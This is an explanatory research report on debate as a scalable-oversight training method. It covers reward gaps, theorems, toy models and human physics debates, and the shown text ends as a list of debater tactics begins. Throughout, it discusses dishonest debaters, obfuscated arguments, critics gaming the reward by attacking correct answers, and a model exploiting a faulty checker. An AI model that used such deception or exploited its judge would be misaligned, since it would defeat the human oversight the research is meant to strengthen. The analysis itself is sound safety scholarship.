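# Debater truthfulness, argument length and the reliability of debate as a training signal for AI

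## How a debate becomes a reward, and what makes the reward reliable

In debate training, two AI systems argue over an answer in front of a judge, and the judge's verdict becomes the reward they learn from. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for questions whose answers people cannot judge unaided. Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, which *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) defines as the problem of supervising AI systems more intelligent than humans.

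A judge may reward an answer because it is persuasive, even if it is false. Whether true answers still win depends largely on how truthful the debaters are and how long an argument the question needs. Researchers define both truthfulness and argument length in several ways.

### Answers that people cannot check

Many AI assistants have been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or rank a model's answers, a second model learns to imitate these judgments, and the first model is then trained to earn high scores from the second. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out that when people cannot tell true answers from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful rather than to be truthful.

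Checking can fail for ordinary reasons. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) gives three examples. The reader may lack the expertise to check a solution to a graduate-level physics problem. A literature review takes hours to evaluate, and spotting a race condition (a software fault that appears only when two processes happen to run in an unlucky order) takes careful reasoning. The volume of material to check makes these problems worse. *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* (Cawley, 2026) reports a study which found that verification "has not kept pace" with the use of AI-generated code.

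Irving and colleagues arrange tasks by how much help the supervisor needs. A person can demonstrate some tasks, and can recognise success in others that they cannot perform, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot. In still harder tasks, an answer may have flaws too subtle for the person to notice, so one might train a system to point them out. But a reported flaw may be mistaken, and so may the objection to it. In debate, two systems therefore keep answering each other until they reach a statement that the judge can assess.

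Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the choice of a holiday. One debater recommends Alaska and the other Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali because of the weather. The first debater objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, which seems to rule out Bali, but the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge would have chosen wrongly by stopping after the objection, but never had to compare the two places in full. The method depends on a claim that Irving and colleagues present as one to be tested: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, a debater does best by telling the truth, and training should teach it to do so.

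The debate is needed only during training. Afterwards, the system can answer without an opponent or a judge. The training succeeds if it makes those answers better.

### One training step

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs and receives a numerical score for each, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable. In self-play, a special case, the opponent is a copy of the model, so it improves as the model does. Programs for Go and chess reached superhuman strength this way, and Irving and colleagues modelled debate on them. In their version, both debaters state an answer and alternate statements up to a limit, and each tries to maximise its own probability of winning.

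Several recent experiments give the two debaters different roles. The proposer gives an answer, and the critic assesses or attacks it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes such a set-up in enough detail to follow a single step.

The question is a mathematics problem like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school students. The proposer reasons in private, then writes a visible solution ending in a final answer. The critic, which is the same model under a different prompt, reads the question and the visible solution and writes a critique. A smaller model with fixed parameters acts as judge. It reads everything visible and decides whether the final answer is correct. The researchers sample eight verdicts from the judge. The proposer's reward, r, is the fraction of verdicts in its favour, and the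 critic receives 1 − r. If six of the eight verdicts favour the proposer, the proposer receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

The researchers have the correct answers (the ground truth), but in debate training they use them only to measure the effects of training, not to set the reward. The point is to train without the correct answers, since researchers who had them for training could reward the model for matching them and would not need a judge.

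The training algorithm then uses the scores to update the model. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm is proprietary, but Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe a widely used one, group relative policy optimisation. It samples several answers to the same question, scores each, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Answers above the average become more probable and answers below it less so. Suppose four proposals score 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. The average is 0.5, so the first becomes more probable, the last becomes less probable, and the middle two do not change. Because the algorithm responds only to differences within the group, a judge who scored every proposal 0.2 higher would have caused exactly the same update.

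Critiques compete in the same way. Kenton and colleagues hold the earlier part of a debate fixed and sample several continuations. The model uses the same parameters for both roles, so each step trains it as proposer and critic.

### Consultancy

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, a comparison without an opponent, to find out what the opponent contributes to a debate. A single expert argues to the judge for one answer, which by design is wrong half the time. They meant it as a worst case of RLHF, in which one system addresses one rater and nobody contradicts it. Real use is often similar. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in effect judging a consultancy.

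Debate differs from consultancy in two ways. The judge hears both sides, and each side can answer the other. Comparing debate directly with consultancy can't separate the effects of these differences, so Arnesen and colleagues added intermediate forms. Ensembled consultancy averages the judge's verdicts on two separate consultants, one for each answer. Double consultancy shows the judge both consultants' speeches together, but neither consultant has seen the other's. Any advantage debate has over double consultancy must therefore come from refutation.

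Forcing the consultant to defend a wrong answer half the time can also be criticized. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, remark that beating this baseline amounts to showing that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side on half the questions. The alternative is open consultancy, in which the model chooses which answer to argue for. The post *Open consultancy* argues that this can work even with AIs that may be scheming, as long as training pushes them towards the most convincing answers and justifications they can produce. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, use it as their main baseline because it has no critic but also doesn't force the model to defend an assigned answer. It is also closer to training, where a model proposes its own answers.

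### Judge accuracy, proposer accuracy and the reward gap

Three quantities measure success, and one can change without the others. Judge accuracy is how often the judge's verdict matches the ground truth. Proposer accuracy is how often the trained model's own answers are correct. The reward gap is the judge's chance of accepting a correct answer minus its chance of accepting a wrong one.

Much of the experimental literature reports judge accuracy, which is a natural measure if debate is meant to help somebody decide something, but is not enough for evaluating debate as a training method. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* notes that experiments had shown supervisors becoming more accurate, whereas the aim is for the trained models to become more accurate. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues show that judge accuracy can also mislead, using a protocol they call OpenTrust, in which the model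 picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Since current models usually pick correctly, the judge scores very well, but there is no oversight because a wrong answer would have earned the same reward as a right one.

Some algebra shows why the reward gap reveals this. If the judge accepts correct answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b, and a share c of the sampled answers is correct, the group's average reward is b + c(a − b). A correct answer beats this average by (1 − c)(a − b), and a wrong one falls short by c(a − b). Both amounts depend on the judge only through the reward gap, a − b.

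A strict judge that accepts 30% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones has the same reward gap, 0.25, as a lenient judge that accepts 95% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones. If half the answers are correct, both judges give a correct answer 0.125 more than the average reward and a wrong one 0.125 less. Judge accuracy, however, depends heavily on how often the proposer is right.

| Judge | Accepts correct | Accepts wrong | Reward gap | Judge accuracy if 50% of answers are correct | Judge accuracy if 90% are correct |
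|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 30% | 5% | 0.25 | 62.5% | 36.5% |
| Lenient | 95% | 70% | 0.25 | 62.5% | 88.5% |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | 50% | 90% |

In the last column, the most accurate judge provides no training signal. When exactly half the answers are correct, the gap is twice the judge's accuracy, minus one. Experiments that assign sides evenly therefore lose little by reporting accuracy, but relying on it becomes a problem when models choose their own answers.

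Statisticians know the reward gap as Youden's index. In Rad and colleagues' mathematical model, the sign of the gap determines the outcome of training. If the gap is positive, wrong answers gradually die out; if it is zero, the model being trained drifts; and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. A smaller positive gap slows learning but doesn't change the final result. Even with a perfect judge, the model being trained must sometimes produce a correct answer, or there is nothing to reinforce.

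This idealisation needs several corrections. Dividing by the standard deviation restores some of what the averaging removed. In Rad and colleagues' formula for yes-or-no rewards, the learning signal is proportional to the gap divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. When only one answer in ten is correct, that ratio is about 0.95 for the strict judge and 0.56 for the lenient one. When nine in ten are correct, the two figures are swapped. Training is therefore faster with a strict judge on hard questions and with a lenient judge on easy ones.

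The two kinds of error also have somewhat different effects in practice. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward signals, describes experiments by Rad and colleagues on programming tasks. At a gap of 0.3, the final score was 16.0 with a checker that mostly erred by rejecting good programs and 14.6 with one that mostly erred by accepting bad ones, compared with 20.8 with error-free rewards. Elasky and colleagues suggest that wrongful acceptance is more worrying because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while wrongful rejection only withholds a reward that a good answer deserved.

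The algebra above treats the judge's mistakes as random, but a model can learn to provoke some of them, which calls for the most serious correction. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random mistakes mostly slow learning, whereas wrongful acceptances that the model can learn to trigger may halt or wreck it, sometimes even if they are rare at first. They describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a checker for arithmetic problems wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without the fault. Because of such judge exploitation, a reward gap measured before training may not last. Kenton and colleagues therefore track the Matthews correlation coefficient between the judge's verdicts and the ground truth throughout training. This coefficient has the same sign as the reward gap and is zero when the gap is zero. They use a fall in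 the coefficient as their measure of exploitation, and plot it alongside reward and proposer accuracy. Rising reward with falling accuracy is another sign of exploitation, but rising reward alone could equally mean that the answers are improving.

Averaging the gap over questions can also be misleading. The update compares answers to the same question, so only the gap within each question drives learning. A judge that accepts most answers to easy questions and rejects most answers to hard ones will show a large gap overall, even if it cannot tell two answers to the same question apart.

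Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues prefer to measure the reward gap as a difference in log probabilities. If a judge believes a truthful agent with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29, while the plain gap is 0.2. On their measure, the strict judge above scores far higher than the lenient one (1.79 against 0.31). Which measure is appropriate depends on whether the trainer rewards agents with the judge's probability or its logarithm. Kenton and colleagues use the plain average of the verdicts as the reward. Arnesen and colleagues tried both forms and found that rewarding the judge's confidence directly produced slightly stronger debaters.

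### What it means for a debater to be truthful

In many experiments, researchers assign one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one. "The honest debater" then means the one assigned the correct answer, whether or not the model believes it.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) object in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* that a debater defending a falsehood is lying only if it believes the claim is false. A debater sincerely convinced of a wrong answer might argue for it as well as its opponent argues for the right one, and the supposed disadvantage of lying would then disappear. They therefore measured the models' beliefs before the debates. They put 300 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion to four models, five times each, and took each model's most frequent answer as its stance. Then they reworded the questions and discarded every one on which any model was inconsistent, which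 left 145. A stable answer may not amount to a belief, but it can be measured separately from the side the model is assigned.

Debater truthfulness can also mean how often a model chooses the correct answer when left to choose, before any debate training. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), the model that chose its own side picked the correct answer on 88% of questions about a supplied text, 84% of questions without one and 71% of questions involving images. A high rate makes the judge look more accurate than it is, as OpenTrust shows. It also gives reinforcement learning many correct answers to work with. But these rates describe present models, and a successor trained differently might start with a different rate.

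A debater can hold the correct side, believe in it, and still intend to mislead by quoting selectively. Kenton and colleagues induced something like this intent by prompting the proposer to give a wrong final answer and, in some runs, prompting the critic to lead the judge to the wrong verdict. They rightly call the test relatively mild, because an instruction in a prompt is a weak substitute for an aim that a model has acquired in training and has some reason to conceal.

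The original proposal treats truthfulness, in any of these senses, as a possible result of training. Irving and colleagues assume only that both debaters try to win, and hope that honesty will emerge as the winning strategy. An experiment that assigns one debater to argue for the true answer can show whether truth has an advantage with a given judge, but it doesn't show whether a model in training would discover that advantage and act on it.

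### Argument length, depth, turns and words

Argument length is the number of steps a complete argument needs for someone to be able to check every step. It depends on the question and on the best argument available for the answer. The debate itself may be far shorter.

Suppose the proposer has added up 1,024 figures. A full check takes about a thousand additions. In a debate, the proposer states the total for each half of the list, the critic names the half it disputes, and they repeat the process on that half. After ten divisions they disagree about a single figure, which the judge can look up. The argument length is about a thousand, and the recursion depth, the number of times the dispute descends from a claim to one of its parts, is ten. Irving and colleagues explain that debates can be short because the full reason for an answer is a tree of points and counterpoints, and the debate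 follows one path down it. Showing that this path is evidence about the whole tree requires a proof, and the proofs rely on assumptions about the debaters.

The number of turns is how often the debaters speak. Descending a level takes turns, but debaters can also take many turns repeating themselves without descending. Word count is an even cruder measure of depth. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes another quantity, the amount the judge has to read. In one of the paper's constructions, a proposer writes out the result of every elementary operation in a computation and a critic points to one alleged error. For a computation of about a million operations, the transcript has more than a million entries, but the critic intervenes once and the judge needs to look at only 23 bits.

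Experiments mostly vary the number of turns and words, because these are easy to change. Kenton and colleagues compare debates with and without a rebuttal from the proposer, and try limits of 50, 100 and 150 words on critiques and rebuttals. These limits affect how fully a critic can explain a flaw, but they don't change the length of the mathematical argument itself. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found no significant effect from the number of turns, and suggest that their school arithmetic questions may have been too simple for extra turns to matter. That seems right, because a null result about turns is weak evidence about argument length unless the questions needed the extra depth.

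### A toy model of the reward gap

The following toy model is original to this report. A proposer gives an answer. If the answer is wrong, a critic raises a real flaw with probability d, and a judge believes it with probability h. If the answer is correct, the critic raises a spurious flaw with probability s, and the judge believes it with probability g. The judge accepts the answer unless the critic convinces it that there is a flaw.

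Wrong answers then win acceptance with probability 1 − dh and correct ones with probability 1 − sg. Subtracting the first from the second gives the reward gap:

reward gap = dh − sg

Suppose the critic points out a real flaw in a wrong answer with probability d = 0.8 and raises a spurious objection to a correct one with probability s = 0.1. Suppose also that the judge believes real flaws with probability h = 0.9 and spurious ones with probability g = 0.5. The judge then believes an objection to 72% of wrong answers and 5% of correct ones, a gap of 0.67. If the critic attacks every correct answer, so that s = 1, and nothing else changes, the gap drops to 0.22. If d and s are both 1 and the judge believes both kinds of objection equally often, the gap is zero.

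The critic's reward encourages it to raise s, because on a correct answer it earns sg on average, which grows with s as long as the judge is ever fooled. Under a reward of 1 − r, a critic loses nothing by attacking. Kenton and colleagues found that their critic conceded often early in training but rarely later, even when prompted to confirm correct solutions. So s should rise towards 1 unless the rules prevent it. If s reaches 1 and the critic also finds every real flaw, the gap becomes h − g, the judge's ability to tell a real flaw from an invented one.

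The formula understates the gap for the aggressive critic, because it assumes that this critic stays silent when it misses the real flaw in a wrong answer, even though it attacks every correct answer. If the critic instead invents a flaw whenever it finds no real one, some wrong answers fail for bad reasons and the gap becomes d(h − g), or 0.32 rather than 0.22 with the numbers above. The formula also leaves out judges' own knowledge and any replies from proposers. Replies could make judges less likely to believe real flaws as well as invented ones. More importantly, the formula holds all four probabilities fixed, although training changes them.

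Argument length affects the reward mainly by changing d. A competent critic will nearly always find the mistake in a three-line proof but may miss it in a proof of three thousand lines, and a proposer that intends to mislead can choose mistakes that are hard to find. If the critic still always attacks and h − g stays at 0.4, the gap shrinks from 0.32 to 0.16 to 0.04 as d falls from 0.8 to 0.4 to 0.1. When nobody can locate an argument's flaw, d is zero, and the judge rewards the wrong answer as often as the right one.

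## Theorems for ideal debaters and for arguments written out in full

The oldest theorem about debate, from Irving and colleagues' original proposal, assumes that debaters never miss a flaw. Under that assumption, a short debate can replace even an enormously long argument. Later theorems allow debaters of limited ability but require one of them to write out the whole argument.

### What a judge with limited time can decide

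Complexity theory sorts problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length n of the question. In Irving and colleagues' theorem, the judge is a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. An exponential function such as 2ⁿ eventually exceeds any such power.

The problems that the judge can solve alone make up the class P. If given a possible solution to check, the judge can also settle the problems in NP, much as a person who can't solve a sudoku can still check a completed grid. Irving and colleagues liken P to the tasks that people can demonstrate, and NP to the tasks that people can only judge, such as the robot's backflip.

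Debate adds a critic who replies to the proposer. If each makes one statement, the proposer can be sure of winning when some statement x passes the judge's check whatever reply y the critic chooses. A second exchange allows questions of the form "is there an x₁ such that for every y₁ there is an x₂ such that for every y₂ the check succeeds?", and further exchanges lengthen the chain. If the number of statements may grow polynomially with n, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger.

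The proof is short. By a textbook result, one can rewrite any problem in PSPACE as a statement made of alternating "there is" and "for every" clauses, followed by a check that runs in polynomial time. The proposer chooses a value for each "there is", the critic chooses one for each "for every", and the judge runs the check. The proposer can keep a true statement true whatever the critic chooses, and the critic can likewise keep a false one false. So under perfect play, the proposer wins exactly when the statement is true.

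Go, with a limit on the number of moves, has this form. If two perfect players play one game, a novice who knows the rules can tell whether the first player can force a win by counting the score.

PSPACE is also the upper limit for this kind of debate. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues point out in *Writeup*, a 2020 account of debate research at OpenAI, that a program could find the winner by searching through the possible debates one at a time, needing memory only for the debate it was examining.

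The theorem assumes that the designer can choose a judge to suit the problem. But nobody designs human judges, and people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. Irving and colleagues therefore call the result an analogy and leave the question of whether people judge well enough to experiments.

### Ten rounds for 1,024 steps

Many problems in PSPACE don't look like games. Halving, which the previous section applied to a sum, also works for a computation in which every step depends on the one before.

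Suppose a program runs for 1,024 steps and the debaters disagree about its result. The proposer gives the result and the program's state (the full contents of its memory) after step 512. If the result is wrong, there must be an error in the first or second half of the run, and the critic says which. If it picks the second half, the proposer gives the state after step 768, and the critic chooses again. After ten rounds, the dispute has shrunk to a single step, perhaps the one from state 700 to state 701, and the judge carries out that step to see who is right.

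Doubling the length of the computation adds only one round, so n rounds are enough for 2ⁿ steps, and twenty rounds for about a million. A debate of polynomial length can therefore settle a dispute about an exponentially long computation, as long as the program's state is small enough to write down.

The judge doesn't need to read the whole debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any problem that debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the input length n. They put it at around 20 bits for an input of a million bits. That is roughly the minimum for a question that depends on every bit of the input, and their own construction can need more. In it, the judge reads about log₂ m + 3 bits, where m is the size of the computation that the original judge would have performed. If m is n²,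 that is about 43 bits for the same input. The debaters again have unlimited computation, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the judge could read so little if they didn't.

### Cross-examination

Halving fails if the program's state is too large for the judge to read. The proposer can then describe the middle state only vaguely, and once the critic has chosen which half to challenge, the proposer can interpret the description in whatever way makes that half correct.

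Barnes and colleagues found the same trick in ordinary language. In a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, one debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't mean the water spills over. If the phrase includes the air, the displacement doesn't increase. The debater used whichever meaning the opponent was not attacking.

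Their remedy was cross-examination. The critic may question a copy of the proposer as it was when it made the statement, before it knew what the critic would attack. This is easy with language models, since one can leave the later messages out of the copy's input. The critic asks whether "the iceberg" includes the air. If different copies answer consistently, the critic attacks the part of the argument that this answer makes false; otherwise, it shows the judge the contradiction.

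In theory, cross-examination extends the problems debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP contains the problems for which a "yes" answer has a proof that may be exponentially long and that a computer can check in exponential time. A polynomial-time judge could not read such a proof, and the proposer could not recite it during the debate. But the critic can question copies of the proposer that don't know why they are being asked or what the other copies have answered, so they must all answer as if from one fixed document. This in effect commits the proposer to the whole proof at the start. If the proof is flawed, a perfect critic knows where, asks for the few bits around the flaw, and shows them to the judge.

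Barnes and colleagues doubt that this game is stable. It rewards a debater for agreeing with its own copies while remaining unpredictable to its opponent, which is also a copy. They compare it to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players. Teammates lose unless they make the same move, but they cannot agree on one in secret. Barnes and colleagues suspect that such a game has no equilibrium, which would be a problem for a method justified by how debaters behave at equilibrium.

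### Honesty between perfect players

In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. In the PSPACE theorem, a proposer with a true claim can always win, and a critic can always defeat a false claim. A proposer that may choose its claim therefore does best by making a true one. "Truthful" here means defending the correct side without mistakes, and the proof does not depend on the debaters' beliefs or intentions.

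The theorem doesn't cover debaters that are careless or only partly truthful. In the 1,024-step dispute, the proposer knows where its error is and can make sure that only one half is false in each round. If the critic picks the wrong half even once, the steps still in dispute are all correct and the proposer wins. A critic that is right 99% of the time in each round catches the lie in 90% of debates. One that is right 90% of the time catches it in 35%, and one that guesses catches it once in 1,024 debates. If the computation is about a million steps long, the 90% critic's success rate drops to 12%. Extra length therefore reduces the reward gap for an imperfect critic, though much more slowly than if the critic had to search the steps at random.

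Even with a perfect critic, the reward may not train a dishonest proposer to become more honest. If the critic defeats every false claim, a proposer whose argument contains one small lie gets the same zero reward as one that invents everything. Barnes and colleagues worry that a judge might prefer complete honesty to dishonesty but not reliably reward a debater for being less dishonest, which would make honest strategies hard to learn.

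Training may also fail to stay at the equilibrium. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. They hope nearly optimal debaters will be honest too, if less thorough, but concede that this is "far from a solid argument". The debaters must also be about equally strong, because a much stronger one could tell lies that its opponent can't refute. Self-play helps to keep them evenly matched.

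*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* makes the dependence on perfect play explicit. In its terms, debate "accesses" a class of problems if a person who knew that the model was optimal could trust its answers to them, even without being able to verify those answers. One commenter objected that no physical machine can solve problems outside P, so none can play the strategies that the theorems describe, and safety arguments based on them don't apply to any machine we could build. Another replied that it is still useful to know what would happen at the optimum, just as one has more confidence in a learning algorithm that provably works given unlimited data. The reply seems right, since there would be little reason to try debate if lying were a winning strategy even between perfect debaters. But success between perfect debaters leaves open whether debate works in practice.

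### Is it harder to lie than to refute a lie?

Irving and colleagues' central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In these theorems, that is true in the sense that a refutation needs few words, though it may still need an enormous amount of computation.

An example from Irving and colleagues shows the difference. The debaters are asked how many prime numbers lie below 2²⁰⁰, and the proposer lies by giving a number that is slightly too large. The critic names the half of the range in which the proposer's count is false, and after 200 such rounds the judge only has to test whether a single number is prime. But to choose the right half in the first round, the critic must know how many primes it contains. The best algorithm they cite would take roughly 2¹⁰⁰ steps, so no real computer could refute the lie, though telling it takes almost no computation. The theorem assumes that the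 debaters have unlimited computation, which removes the obstacle that matters most in practice.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the debaters searched imperfectly for good moves. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time. Both debaters saw the whole image. One claimed the correct digit, the other claimed a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. Neither could misreport a pixel, so the liar could mislead only by choosing which pixels to show. With six pixels revealed in all, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. With four, it won on 85.2%, while the judge alone was right 48.2% of the time.

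Two details of this experiment suggest that the honest debater's advantage depends on the liar having to commit to an answer and on the rules letting the honest debater show its evidence. When the liar did not have to name its digit in advance, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The successful lies were also concentrated on a few digits. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to a rule that the debaters could reveal only pixels with ink on them, which meant the honest debater could not point to the blank space where an 8 would have had a stroke.

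### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves several theorems that are closer to practice because they limit the honest debater's computation. "Doubly efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge have a manageable amount of work. The dishonest debater may still use unlimited computation.

The theorems model human judgement as a black box that takes a question and returns yes or no. The problem is to find the result of a T-step procedure in which some steps are mechanical and others are questions for a person. The debaters predict how people would answer, and only the judge puts questions to people.

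The black box is also why the method needs two debaters. A theorem shows that, in principle, a judge who asks random questions can check any claim in PSPACE with the help of a single untrusted prover, which amounts to a consultancy with an extremely shrewd judge. But the proof turns the judge's procedure into algebra and evaluates it at points that correspond to no ordinary question, which no one can do with a person's judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the theorem becomes false once the computation may consult a black box. Competition between two debaters makes efficient checking possible again.

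The simplest of their protocols uses cross-examination and assumes that people's answers are perfectly consistent:

1. The proposer writes out a complete record of the procedure, including the predicted human answers.
2. The critic runs the procedure itself and names one entry that it considers wrong, along with the earlier entries on which that one depends.
3. The judge reads only those entries and repeats the step, asking a person if the step calls for human judgement. If the entry is correct, the proposer wins. Otherwise the critic wins.

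A correct record contains no error for the critic to identify. If the record's final answer is wrong, at least one entry doesn't follow from those before it, and an honest critic can find it by running the procedure once. Extra computation doesn't help the liar. For these problems, the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie holds in a strong sense, because arguing honestly takes little more computation than solving the problem directly.

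The table gives the bounds without constant factors. S is the amount of memory the procedure uses, l is the length of a question to a person, and K measures how sensitive the procedure is to small changes in people's answers.

| Protocol | Honest debater's computation | Judge's computation | Questions to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving, consistent answers | T log T | S log T | Constant |
| Full record, consistent answers | T log T | l log T | Constant |
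| Full record, noisy answers | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

If people answer consistently, the judge needs to ask them at most one question, however many steps the procedure has. Brown-Cohen and colleagues are thinking of tasks such as drafting contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and no expert could read every draft produced during training. Unlike Irving and colleagues, they would keep running the debate after training, but without human judges. They would trust the proposer's answer unless the critic found a fault.

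### When people's answers are noisy

People disagree with one another, so their answers are partly random, and a dishonest proposer can exploit this. Irving and colleagues had already noticed that a debater simulating a random process could pick favorable results at each step, so that every step looked plausible but the overall outcome was extremely unlikely.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol removes this choice. At each step, the proposer states the probability that a person would answer yes. Each debater then supplies a random number between 0 and 1 through cross-examination, without seeing the other's. The debaters add the two numbers and discard any whole part. The result is a fair random number if at least one debater is honest. If it is no greater than the stated probability, the recorded answer is yes. The critic may stop the debate at any step to dispute the stated probability.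 The judge then asks people the question from that step many times, and the proposer loses if the share of yes answers is too far from the stated probability.

They illustrate this with a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The proposer leaves out one study, stating that a person would find a clear flaw in its method with probability ¾, and the critic objects. The judge asks human raters about that study alone. If about three quarters of them see the flaw, the proposer wins.

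The extra condition is a limit on the procedure's sensitivity, K. A procedure has sensitivity K if changing the probabilities of people's answers by at most some small amount changes the probability of the final result by less than K times that amount. Without this limit, the proposer could misstate every probability by too little for the judge to notice and still reverse the conclusion.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all of which must pass, and people approve each step with probability 0.998. The whole argument then passes only 13.5% of the time. If the proposer states 0.9999 at every step, it passes 90.5% of the time, although no single figure is off by more than 0.002. K is therefore at least 405 and K² is over 160,000, so asking people about all 1,000 steps directly would take less human effort. The protocol saves effort only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T. A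 majority vote over 1,000 separate questions, each with a 90% chance of a yes, easily meets this condition, with K below 3. The saving therefore depends on how the steps depend on one another as well as how many there are.

A constant number can still be large, even when K is small. With the constants in the published protocol and K equal to 1, the judge would have to collect about 20 million answers to the disputed question. The theorem describes how the judge's work grows with the length of the argument, and a sharper analysis could probably reduce the 20 million a great deal.

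In the noisy protocol, these bounds mean that an honest proposer with a correct claim wins at least 60% of the time against any critic, and a proposer with a wrong claim wins at most 40% of the time against an honest critic. The reward gap between them is therefore at least 0.2. With consistent answers, the gap is 1. Repeating the noisy debate 101 times and taking the majority verdict would raise the 60% to about 98%. Both gaps depend on an honest critic who can check the whole record. If a record of a million steps contains one error and the critic can check only 10,000 steps at random, it finds the error 1% of the time.

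"Correct" here means the result that the procedure would give with people's actual answers, so if people are reliably wrong about a question, the honest debater must predict their mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if human answers are wrong on some questions. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists systematic human error as a major problem for debate.

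### The price of a complete record

The debaters' work grows with the length of the argument, but the judge's hardly does. The proposer must write out every step in a form that people could check, and the critic must be able to work through all of it. The proposer may suggest its own plan instead of following a method supplied by people, provided that it justifies the plan and a sufficiently patient person could verify the whole justification by reading it.

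For many answers, such a justification may be far too long to write. A model may use patterns from an enormous amount of text to recognise that a translation is right, and an argument that a person could check might have to go through much of that text. The model's own reasoning could be short even if the checkable version ran to trillions of steps. T is the length of the checkable version, so a bound of T log T helps little in such cases.

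The PSPACE theorem applies to arguments that nobody writes out in full, but its honest debater may need unlimited computation. Ideally, the two results could be combined by having debaters with limited computation give a short summary and expand only the disputed part. But the critic must then know which part to dispute, and a dishonest proposer can offer an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither debater can locate.

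## Human debates on physics and the flaws nobody could locate

Barnes and colleagues encountered obfuscated arguments while trying to make debate work between people. In the second half of 2019, their team at OpenAI used human experts as stand-ins for highly capable AI systems. They reasoned that if laypeople can't design incentives that make a physicist give correct answers, they will probably also struggle to train a system with superhuman knowledge of physics.

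### Who debated, and about what

One debater defended the correct answer and had to be honest, while the other defended a clearly worse answer using whatever tactics worked. Team members and contractors played the debaters, and sometimes one person played both sides. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that require careful understanding of concepts but little mathematics. One problem is whether the water level changes when floating ice containing an air bubble melts.

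The team wanted questions that the debaters could answer reliably, that attentive judges often got wrong, and that no single insight would settle. A question about slinkies caused trouble because videos clearly showed what a slinky does, but none of the debaters could explain why. The team did not expect debate to work when a debater's only reason was that people had seen it happen, so they avoided such questions. The failures below therefore occurred on questions that people could reason through.

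Finding good judges was also difficult. The team first planned to show transcripts to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, but the workers rushed. It then tried able, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when these judges spent about an hour on them. After that, the team mostly tested new rules internally. It wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

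The work continued in 2020. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes a screening test for judges from another online platform. Judges had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debate questions would still be hard for them.

The team repeatedly looked for ways to beat the rules and then changed the rules to block them. This is a good way to discover how debate can fail, but it doesn't measure how often it fails.

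### Rules against evasion and ambiguity

In the early free-form debates, the dishonest debater often ignored questions or pretended not to understand them. In a debate about floating ice, one debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The opponent asked what "varying" meant and added a new question. Judges struggled to track which objections still needed an answer.

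The team therefore divided debates into rounds. Both debaters state their arguments at the same time, each with two to four supporting claims and at most 250 characters. They then object to each other's arguments, and each debater concedes or contests each objection to its own. One contested objection becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. To be cautious, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

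Barnes and Christiano list several tactics and the rules that the team added against them:

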